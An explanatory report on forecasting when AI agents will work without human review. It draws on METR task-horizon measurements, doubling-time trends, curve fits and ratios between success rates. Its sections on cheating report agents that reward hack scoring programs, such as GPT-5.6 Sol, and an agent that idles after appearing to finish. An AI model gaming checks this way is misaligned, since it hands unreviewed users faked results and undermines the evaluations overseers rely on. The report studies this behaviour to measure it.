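# Forecasting when AI agents will do long tasks without human review, from trends in task length and success rate

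## What is a task horizon, and what counts as running without review?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. An agent's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. If that growth continues, there should come a date when people give agents long tasks and use the results without reviewing them. Whether this follows depends on what METR measures and on what counts as review.

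### How METR measures a horizon

To measure task horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, using rules inferred from examples, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Each task comes with written instructions and needs little outside knowledge, and a program scores the result. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks.

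METR then times people on the same tasks. For the longer ones, it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, put them in the same computing environment as the agents, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The original paper uses more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so three people who needed one, two and four hours would give a task length of two hours. Kwa and colleagues prefer this to the ordinary average because human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts agents' success better. For seven research-engineering tasks, people instead had a fixed eight hours, and their average score became the pass mark.

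These timings are the least reliable part of the measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyse METR's public data and count about four human attempts for a typical task. For 29 percent of the tasks there is no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. The timings also exclude failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, the attempt doesn't affect the task's estimated length, even though the failure suggests that the task is long. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that their pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. They calculated a 50 percent horizon of about an hour and a half for the contractors themselves, which they consider artificially low.

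ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Taking account of failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon would become less than two hours or more than nine. The doubling time hardly changed, so horizons are much better for measuring progress between models than for measuring what any one model can do.

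A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR times people who have never seen the project before. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced insider may be far faster. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81.

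METR then gives each AI model a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and manages its loop of actions, and runs the model six times independently on each task. Each run counts as either a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, which are runs that satisfied the scoring program by cheating, and correct those runs' scores.

Last comes the curve. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. (Tasks that closely resemble one another get less weight, so that many variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.) The predicted chance of success is

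p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the task length, and h and β are two numbers that the fit chooses for that agent. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Take an invented agent with h equal to four hours and β equal to 1. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
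|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A horizon is the task length that corresponds to a given success rate. The 50 percent horizon is four hours and the 80 percent horizon is one hour, so the horizon ratio is 4. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for calculating the horizon at any success rate from the same two fitted numbers.

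Agents' success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50 percent horizon of four hours does not mean that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing every four-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose 50 percent horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If people could tell in advance which tasks belonged to the reliable third, they could stop checking those long before the average success rate looked safe. Otherwise, they would have to treat every task in that range as having about a 50 percent chance of failure.

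The curve also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from three minutes to six or from three hours to six. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the curve's shape from the data. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and that outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's simpler curve holds up fairly well for long tasks.

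### Task length, agent runtime and unchecked work

METR says that a task horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for four hours, though people often read it that way. A January note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, by one of the original paper's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50 percent success rate.

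Three quantities matter here, all measured in hours. Suppose an agent spends twelve minutes on a job that would take a contractor four hours, and the person who asked for it then reads every line. The task length is four hours. The agent runtime, which is the clock time the agent works, is twelve minutes. The length of work the person accepted without review is zero.

An agent's runtime is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran three agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering exam questions, coding, computer use and research. With no time limit and no instruction about how long to work, the median runtime was 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier trial, they asked agents to rebuild whole programs from scratch, which could take a person hours or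 days. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes and passed 65 percent of the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 61 percent in an average of 17.5 minutes, about a fifth of the time.

Runtime also depends on what the user asks for. The same researchers told agents to work for a set period, with three different periods for each task, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. But the longer period seldom helped. For nearly two thirds of the tasks the score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. Some of the extra time was empty: in 14 of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then went to sleep until time was up. (There were exceptions. On one computer-use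 task Fable scored 36 percent when asked for 15 minutes of work and 100 percent when asked for an hour.)

An agent that has run for two days may still be unable to do a two-day task, and people may not trust its result. Runtimes can shrink while horizons grow if newer models work faster.

The forecast is about the length of tasks that people let agents do without checking the work. This depends on how people behave, so benchmark runs cannot measure it. Task length is the natural unit because a claim like "people no longer check four-hour tasks" describes how much work goes unchecked, regardless of how quickly the agent did it.

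### Grades of supervision

"Without review" can describe several arrangements, which differ in what a person does during the work and afterwards.

| Grade | While the agent works | Before the result goes into use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A person permits every consequential step | A person may or may not check the whole |
| Intervention on suspicion | A person watches and steps in if something looks wrong | A person usually checks the result |
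| Review of finished work only | Nobody watches | A person checks every result |
| Sampled review | Nobody watches | A person checks some of the results |
| None | Nobody watches | Nobody checks |

Software engineers already move between most of these. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's guide from July, describes approving each consequential action as the default for most people. Its weakness is approval fatigue, where the requests start to feel alike and people agree without looking. Osmani says professional practice is centred one step further on, where the engineer hands over a bounded task and stays near enough to interrupt. The engineer then relies on evidence the agent can produce itself, such as passing tests or screenshots. At the far end is "management by exception", in which many agents work through a queue and a person steps in only when something fails.

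Osmani's ladder ranks how much freedom agents have, but it doesn't cover whether anyone reads their work. An agent with great freedom may still return all its work for a person to inspect. In this report, review means a human check of the finished work before it goes into use. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature that passes some approvals to a second agent. Tests and reviewing agents may catch many errors, and may be why a person feels able to stop looking, but a result that only machines have checked still counts as unreviewed.

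A forecast has to name the grade it is about, because each grade will arrive at a different date. The demanding version concerns the unreviewed run, in which an agent completes a task without intervention and someone uses the result without reviewing it. Under sampled review, every result outside the sample fits that description, so a firm that reads one result in twenty leaves 95 percent of its agents' work unreviewed. But that firm keeps learning how often its agents fail, while a firm that reads none does not. Sampling is therefore easier to justify than no review and will probably spread sooner. A forecast that allows sampling should state the sampling rate, along with the task length and the kind of work.

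People most often mistake work for unreviewed when it is reviewed only at the end. An agent may run for three hours without intervention, and its user may still check the result line by line. In METR's trial on its own repository, the agents worked alone, and Kwa and colleagues then had people score each solution as they would a colleague's proposed change, which took the maintainers three and a half minutes on average. METR's main benchmark works in much the same way, since no one helps the agent during a run and a program scores every result afterwards. Conversely, a user may approve forty commands one by one and then publish the result without reading it as a whole.

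This makes intervention a risky proxy for review. Interventions are easy to count because they appear in an agent's logs as messages, refusals and stops. Reading often happens later and in another program, so the logs may miss it. Stretches without intervention could therefore grow longer whether people review everything or nothing.

### The forecasting argument

The simplest form of the argument is that horizons grow exponentially, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length rises as they grow, and people stop checking tasks of that length once the rate is high enough. For example, if the invented agent's 50 percent horizon doubles twice, from four hours to 16, and the steepness of the curve stays the same, its predicted success rate on a four-hour task rises from 50 to 80 percent. Anyone who knows the doubling time and the success rate at which people stop checking can then estimate when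 they will stop checking tasks of a given length.

The argument has three links, and each can fail without the others.

The forecast depends on the trend continuing. Kwa and colleagues found that task horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

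Success on the benchmark has to carry over to real work. The original paper's extrapolation to agents that can automate month-long software tasks applies only if "these results generalize to real-world software tasks". In METR's tasks, a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and none of the tasks involves working with other people or agents. Much of the work that people would like to stop checking requires such collaboration and can go badly wrong after a single mistake.

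The task horizon helps least with the last link in the forecast, predicting when people will decide to stop checking. In its January note, METR warns that a 50 percent horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate tasks shorter than that. Some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more before it is worth automating. METR adds that an agent that needs half as many interventions may still not save half the labour, because its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. The decision to stop checking also depends on more than the success rate. Approval fatigue can reduce checking to a formality while agents still fail often, and an organisation that one bad result would seriously harm may keep reviewing everything long after the average result has become excellent.

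## How fast have measured horizons grown, and how firm is the trend?

METR has estimated the doubling time on three versions of its task suite, and each estimate is shorter than the one before. The estimate was about seven months in March 2025, a little over four months in January 2026 (for models released since 2023) and 3.6 months in November 2026. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Some of the drop reflects faster progress, and the rest comes from changes to the tasks and to the years included in the fit.

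### Three suites and their doubling times

The first suite's doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, covers models released between 2019 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted at the time that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. That estimate rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about METR's later data. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically.

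METR released its second suite in January 2026. As METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which made little difference to the results, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The doubling times on the two suites, with 95 percent intervals where METR gives them, were:

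| Models in the fit | First suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with first-suite figures for the oldest models) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Recent growth looks faster on the new suite because older models' measured horizons fell and newer models' rose. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35 and 57 percent. The measured horizon of the same GPT-5 model rose 55 percent, from about two and a quarter hours to more than three and a half. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

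The choice of years matters even more. On both suites, the doubling time gets shorter as older models drop out of the fit, which suggests that growth sped up around 2023 or 2024. If horizons had grown at a steady exponential rate, every row of the table would show about the same doubling time. Epoch AI, a research group, tested several measures of AI progress in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* and found acceleration on three of them. Those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. METR's tasks are mostly of that kind too, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

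The November update uses a third suite, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, which corresponds to growth of about fivefold to fiftyfold a year. The interval also contains both of January's doubling times for recent models, 4.3 and 2.9 months. The three estimates therefore give little reason to think that growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

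### How long the horizons are now

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about one hour.

Earlier measurements show how uncertain a figure like this is. The table below gives 50 percent horizons on the January suite. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR (Cotra, 2026).

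| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4 |
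| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

For most of these models, the top of the interval is three or four times the bottom. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, it is twelve times the bottom, so the model's true horizon could be shorter than a working day or longer than a working week.

### Why estimates above 16 hours became unreliable

Fitting a success curve requires failures as well as successes, so the suite must contain enough tasks near and beyond an agent's 50 percent horizon. By early 2026, the suite no longer had enough of these tasks. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in it that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent therefore depends on a handful of tasks, and different results on two or three of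 them can move the horizon by many hours.

METR also knows least about how long the longest tasks take people. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. In the first suite, it had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks. An agent's horizon on long tasks therefore depends on few tasks, and most of their lengths are estimates.

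On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. Models could keep improving past 16 hours without METR being able to tell by how much.

Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake with regularization, which keeps a fitted curve's parameters from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' much less. With plenty of long tasks, the curve would have depended mainly on the test results and much less on the regularization.

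The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but it's unclear how far that can go. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long project often goes faster when different people build different parts, and a project that takes years nearly always breaks down into smaller pieces. There may be few 500-hour tasks that are as hard to divide as an hour of debugging. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

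### When an agent cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR a different problem. It cheated on tasks, and METR could not give a firm figure for its horizon.

Cheating matters this much because an evaluator has to decide what a cheated run counts as. Take an invented agent that passes the scoring program in 60 percent of its runs on 16-hour tasks, with a quarter of those passes coming from cheating. Out of every 100 runs, then, 45 succeed honestly, 15 cheat and 40 fail. Using the success formula with β equal to 1, and treating these runs as the only evidence, the horizon depends on the treatment of the 15:

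| Treatment of cheated runs | Success rate at 16 hours | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60% | 24 hours |
| Leave out | 53% | 18 hours |
| Count as failures | 45% | 13 hours |

None of these three ways of counting runs with cheating is clearly right as a measure of what the agent can do. Counting them as successes rewards exploiting a flaw in the test. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have done the work honestly, and leaving them out assumes that it cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot do. Evaluators also have to find the cheating. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and any cheating it misses raises the measured horizon.

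A forecast of unreviewed work should count a cheated run as a failure, because someone who doesn't check the result won't notice that the agent faked it.

### Two re-analyses of the data

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to ask whether a different curve would predict agents' successes better. METR's success formula is equivalent to

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the task length and α is the model's ability. The left side is the log-odds of success, and it falls by the same amount, β, every time the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made from several joined pieces. The spline could bend anywhere so long as longer tasks never became easier on average, and all the models shared it.

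Their second version uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The spline gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, but an individual task, or a family of related tasks, can be harder or easier than that. They also allowed for the fact that an agent's repeated runs on one task tend to end the same way. In METR's data, 83 percent of sets of runs are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

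To test the two versions, they divided the tasks' 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until they had left out each group once. Both versions scored better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gains came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall in the 2-to-30-minute range where difficulty hardly rises.

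Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best models' horizon grew 17-fold, from about three and a half minutes to an hour, crossing nearly all of that flat stretch. This growth therefore needed less improvement than a 17-fold rise would on longer tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's ability to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). For the strongest models, all the curves gave nearly the same success rates. METR's straight line is therefore a good summary of how ability has grown, even where the horizon in minutes is inaccurate.

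They are less sure about longer tasks. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If there is another flat stretch, say between one week and one month, horizons will grow quickly across it with little improvement in the models. A steep stretch would make progress look as though it had stalled. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, takes this objection further. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and that without such a scale one can't say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. The objection matters less for a forecast about task length, since length is what is being forecast, but a flat or steep stretch would still make the forecast date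 wrong.

The second re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's study of the human task times, was published on 29 November 2026. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around horizons by 14 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time holds up so well because it depends on the ratios between models' horizons. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratios stay the same. The timing error that could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 would therefore move a forecast by only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November rate.

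An error that grows with task length would change the slope, though. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, and the public data cannot rule this out. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating recent models' horizons and overestimating the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

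### The trend's record as a forecast

The trend was first published as a forecast less than two years ago, and horizons have mostly grown faster than it predicted. METR's March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, extrapolated to agents that could do week-long tasks within two to four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029. On METR's own tasks, models reached that length by November 2026.

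The size of the miss depends on the doubling time used. METR's first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, was 56 minutes. Twenty months of growth at one doubling every seven months would have taken the best models to about seven hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months would have taken them to about 30 hours, much closer to the roughly 40 hours METR found. The seven-month rate was the natural choice in March 2025 because it was the long-run average over six years of data, while Kwa and colleagues had noted the faster rate from six data points.

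The forecast errors were small at first. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows that in 2025, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their task length one to three months earlier than the seven-month trend predicted. Not all the errors were in that direction. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a measured horizon of a little over two hours.

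Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a stricter test, because they came with probabilities. On 14 January, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. At the 2019 to 2025 growth rate, the longest horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for the possibility that growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

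Seven weeks later she withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, already half her median forecast for December. She didn't take that number literally, given the uncertainty interval around it, but she gave weight to the 14 long tasks the model could sometimes solve. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that by the end of the year agents would pass 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite, if horizons that long could still be measured.

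A working week, or 40 hours, is above the January median and about equal to the January 80th percentile. It is less than half of March's revised guess, and one more doubling before the end of December would still leave it short, at 80 hours. The comparison is rough, because the November suite has different tasks and METR doesn't test every new model. Still, the January forecast, which started from the long-run trend and allowed for some acceleration, has so far been at least as accurate as the March revision. The revision relied on a jump from five hours to 12 in two and a half months. Taken at face value, that jump implies a doubling time of about two months, which is shorter than the low end of November's interval.

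A predicted slowdown has not appeared so far either. After the January data, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November.

### Exponential, faster or levelling off

Every extrapolation also depends on an assumed shape for the trend. In exponential growth, each doubling of the horizon takes the same time, while in faster-than-exponential growth, each takes less time than the one before. In the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the horizon becomes infinite on a specific date. A logistic trend, which has the same S-shape as the success curve but rises over time, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

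METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of a logistic curve reveals very little about its ceiling. Small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of that ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but there may still be a ceiling. The comparison with the hyperbola also leaves out most of the recent models, which were released after March 2025.

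Past growth in horizons only weakly constrains future growth, as three hypothetical trends illustrate. All three start at 40 hours today. In the first, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In the second, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The third is a logistic curve with the same early doubling time and a ceiling of 400 hours.

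| Trend | A year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 6 hours | 40 hours | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |
| Levels off at 400 hours | 4.4 hours | 40 hours | 210 hours | 370 hours |

Opus 4.5 was the leading model a year ago, and the interval for its measured horizon ran from just under three hours to just over 12, so all three trends are consistent with that measurement. Their projections for a year from now differ by a factor of less than three. After two years, the second trend projects a horizon of more than 25 years of full-time work, while the third projects about nine weeks.

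METR's real data have the same problem. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to the January suite's results, using item-response theory to estimate abilities and the trend together. He scored each model on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The four had nearly the same scores and calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched the actual success rates), but their forecasts of future growth differed greatly.

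More runs of the same models would not help much in telling the curves apart, because the curves differ in how the frontier moves over time, and only new record-setting models add evidence about that. The January trend included 11 such models. The newest ones would provide the most evidence about whether the growth rate is changing, but METR can measure their horizons least precisely.

One faster-than-exponential curve has already failed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, included a curve that had the 80 percent horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, a LessWrong user reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, and a reply called this strong evidence against the curve. Catching up would have taken almost a tenfold increase in under five months. Milder faster-than-exponential curves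 have not been ruled out, because if each doubling takes only a few percent less time than the last, the growth is almost impossible to tell from an exponential over two or three years.

Horizon growth could also accelerate for reasons unrelated to the earlier trend. If long projects really are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Their horizon would then grow very quickly. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written plans don't capture. She suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

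## Why is the 80 percent horizon so much shorter, and what lies beyond it?

An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, however long its tasks are. Forecasts of when agents will work without review therefore depend on horizons at higher success rates, which are far shorter. For models released between late 2025 and spring 2026, the 80 percent horizon was typically a fifth or a sixth of the 50 percent horizon. Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon, and estimates from plausible curves range anywhere from a seventieth to a four-hundredth of the 50 percent horizon.

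### Measured horizon ratios

METR publishes both horizons for each model in a data file, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the October 2026 values. These came after METR's March correction, so the 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours, not the January figure of 5 hours 20 minutes. Brackets show 95 percent intervals, and the ratio is one horizon divided by the other.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Horizon ratio |
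|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) | 6.3 |
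| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) | 5.6 |

Five of the six ratios fall between 4.3 and 6.3, and they show no clear trend. On METR's first suite, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of two hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Eight months later, the ratio for Mythos Preview was almost the same, although the 50 percent horizon had grown about fivefold on the January suite.

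The exception is Opus 4.6. Its 50 percent horizon is about twice GPT-5.2's, but its 80 percent horizon is only four minutes longer, and shorter than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Measured by the 80 percent horizon alone, the model that led Cotra to withdraw her forecast showed hardly any progress. The 50 percent figure is probably less reliable. METR has few tasks as long as 12 hours, so the top of its interval is 11 times the bottom, compared with six times for the 80 percent horizon. If the model's true 50 percent horizon was six hours, the ratio of its 50 percent horizon to its 80 percent horizon was about 5.

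Statistical evidence also supports using the same ratio for all agents. The ratio depends only on β, the steepness of METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method, which gives each agent its own β, with a version in which all agents share one β. The shared version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Agents may still differ, but METR's data are too noisy to measure the differences reliably, and a ratio of 5 or 6 is a reasonable guess for any recent model.

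Dividing the best 50 percent horizon by the best 80 percent horizon can mislead, because the two may belong to different models. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as Metavert summarises it, put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and 1.5 hours for 80 percent, a ratio of 8. But the 12-hour figure matches Opus 4.6 and the 1.5-hour figure matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither model had a ratio of 8.

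Cheating can also distort the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. In the same report, METR found that at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If agents cheat less on short tasks, any cheating that METR misses raises the 50 percent horizon more than the 80 percent one. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheated runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR gave no 80 percent horizon for the model.

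A different method produces a smaller ratio. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into task length. This allowed it to include benchmarks without exact human times. For the best models of late 2025, it found a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 3. The 80 percent horizon ranged from 20 minutes on GDPval, which covers professional work in 44 occupations, to 1.1 hours on a set of machine-learning competitions.

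Scoring probably explains part of the difference. METR counts every run, whereas Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half its runs. This rounds a 60 percent success rate up to 100 percent and a 40 percent rate down to zero, which makes the curve steeper and brings the two horizons closer together. METR's larger ratio is therefore the better one to use when deciding whether to check a single run.

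### Three curves and the ratios they imply

Ratios at 95 or 99 percent are extrapolations, and they depend on how success is assumed to fall with task length. Under METR's logistic curve, setting the success rate to q and solving for the task length t gives

h / t = (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon, so h / t is the horizon ratio. The fraction q / (1 − q) is the odds of success: 4 to 1 at 80 percent, 9 to 1 at 90 percent, 19 to 1 at 95 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent. When β is 1, the horizon ratio simply equals the odds. Recent agents have shallower curves than that, and a ratio of 5 at 80 percent corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

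Writing R for the ratio at 80 percent, the ratio at any other success rate is

R^(logit(q) / logit(0.8))

where logit(q) is the natural logarithm of the odds. The exponent is 1.58 at 90 percent, 2.12 at 95 percent and 3.31 at 99 percent. A ratio of 5 at 80 percent therefore becomes 207 at 99 percent.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. An agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50 percent horizon is then a half-life:

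p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the task length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of its four-hour tasks completes a quarter of its eight-hour tasks and about 6 percent of its 16-hour tasks. The 50 percent horizon is 1 / log₂(1/q) times as long as the horizon at success rate q. At 80 percent this ratio is 3.1, so the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent one.

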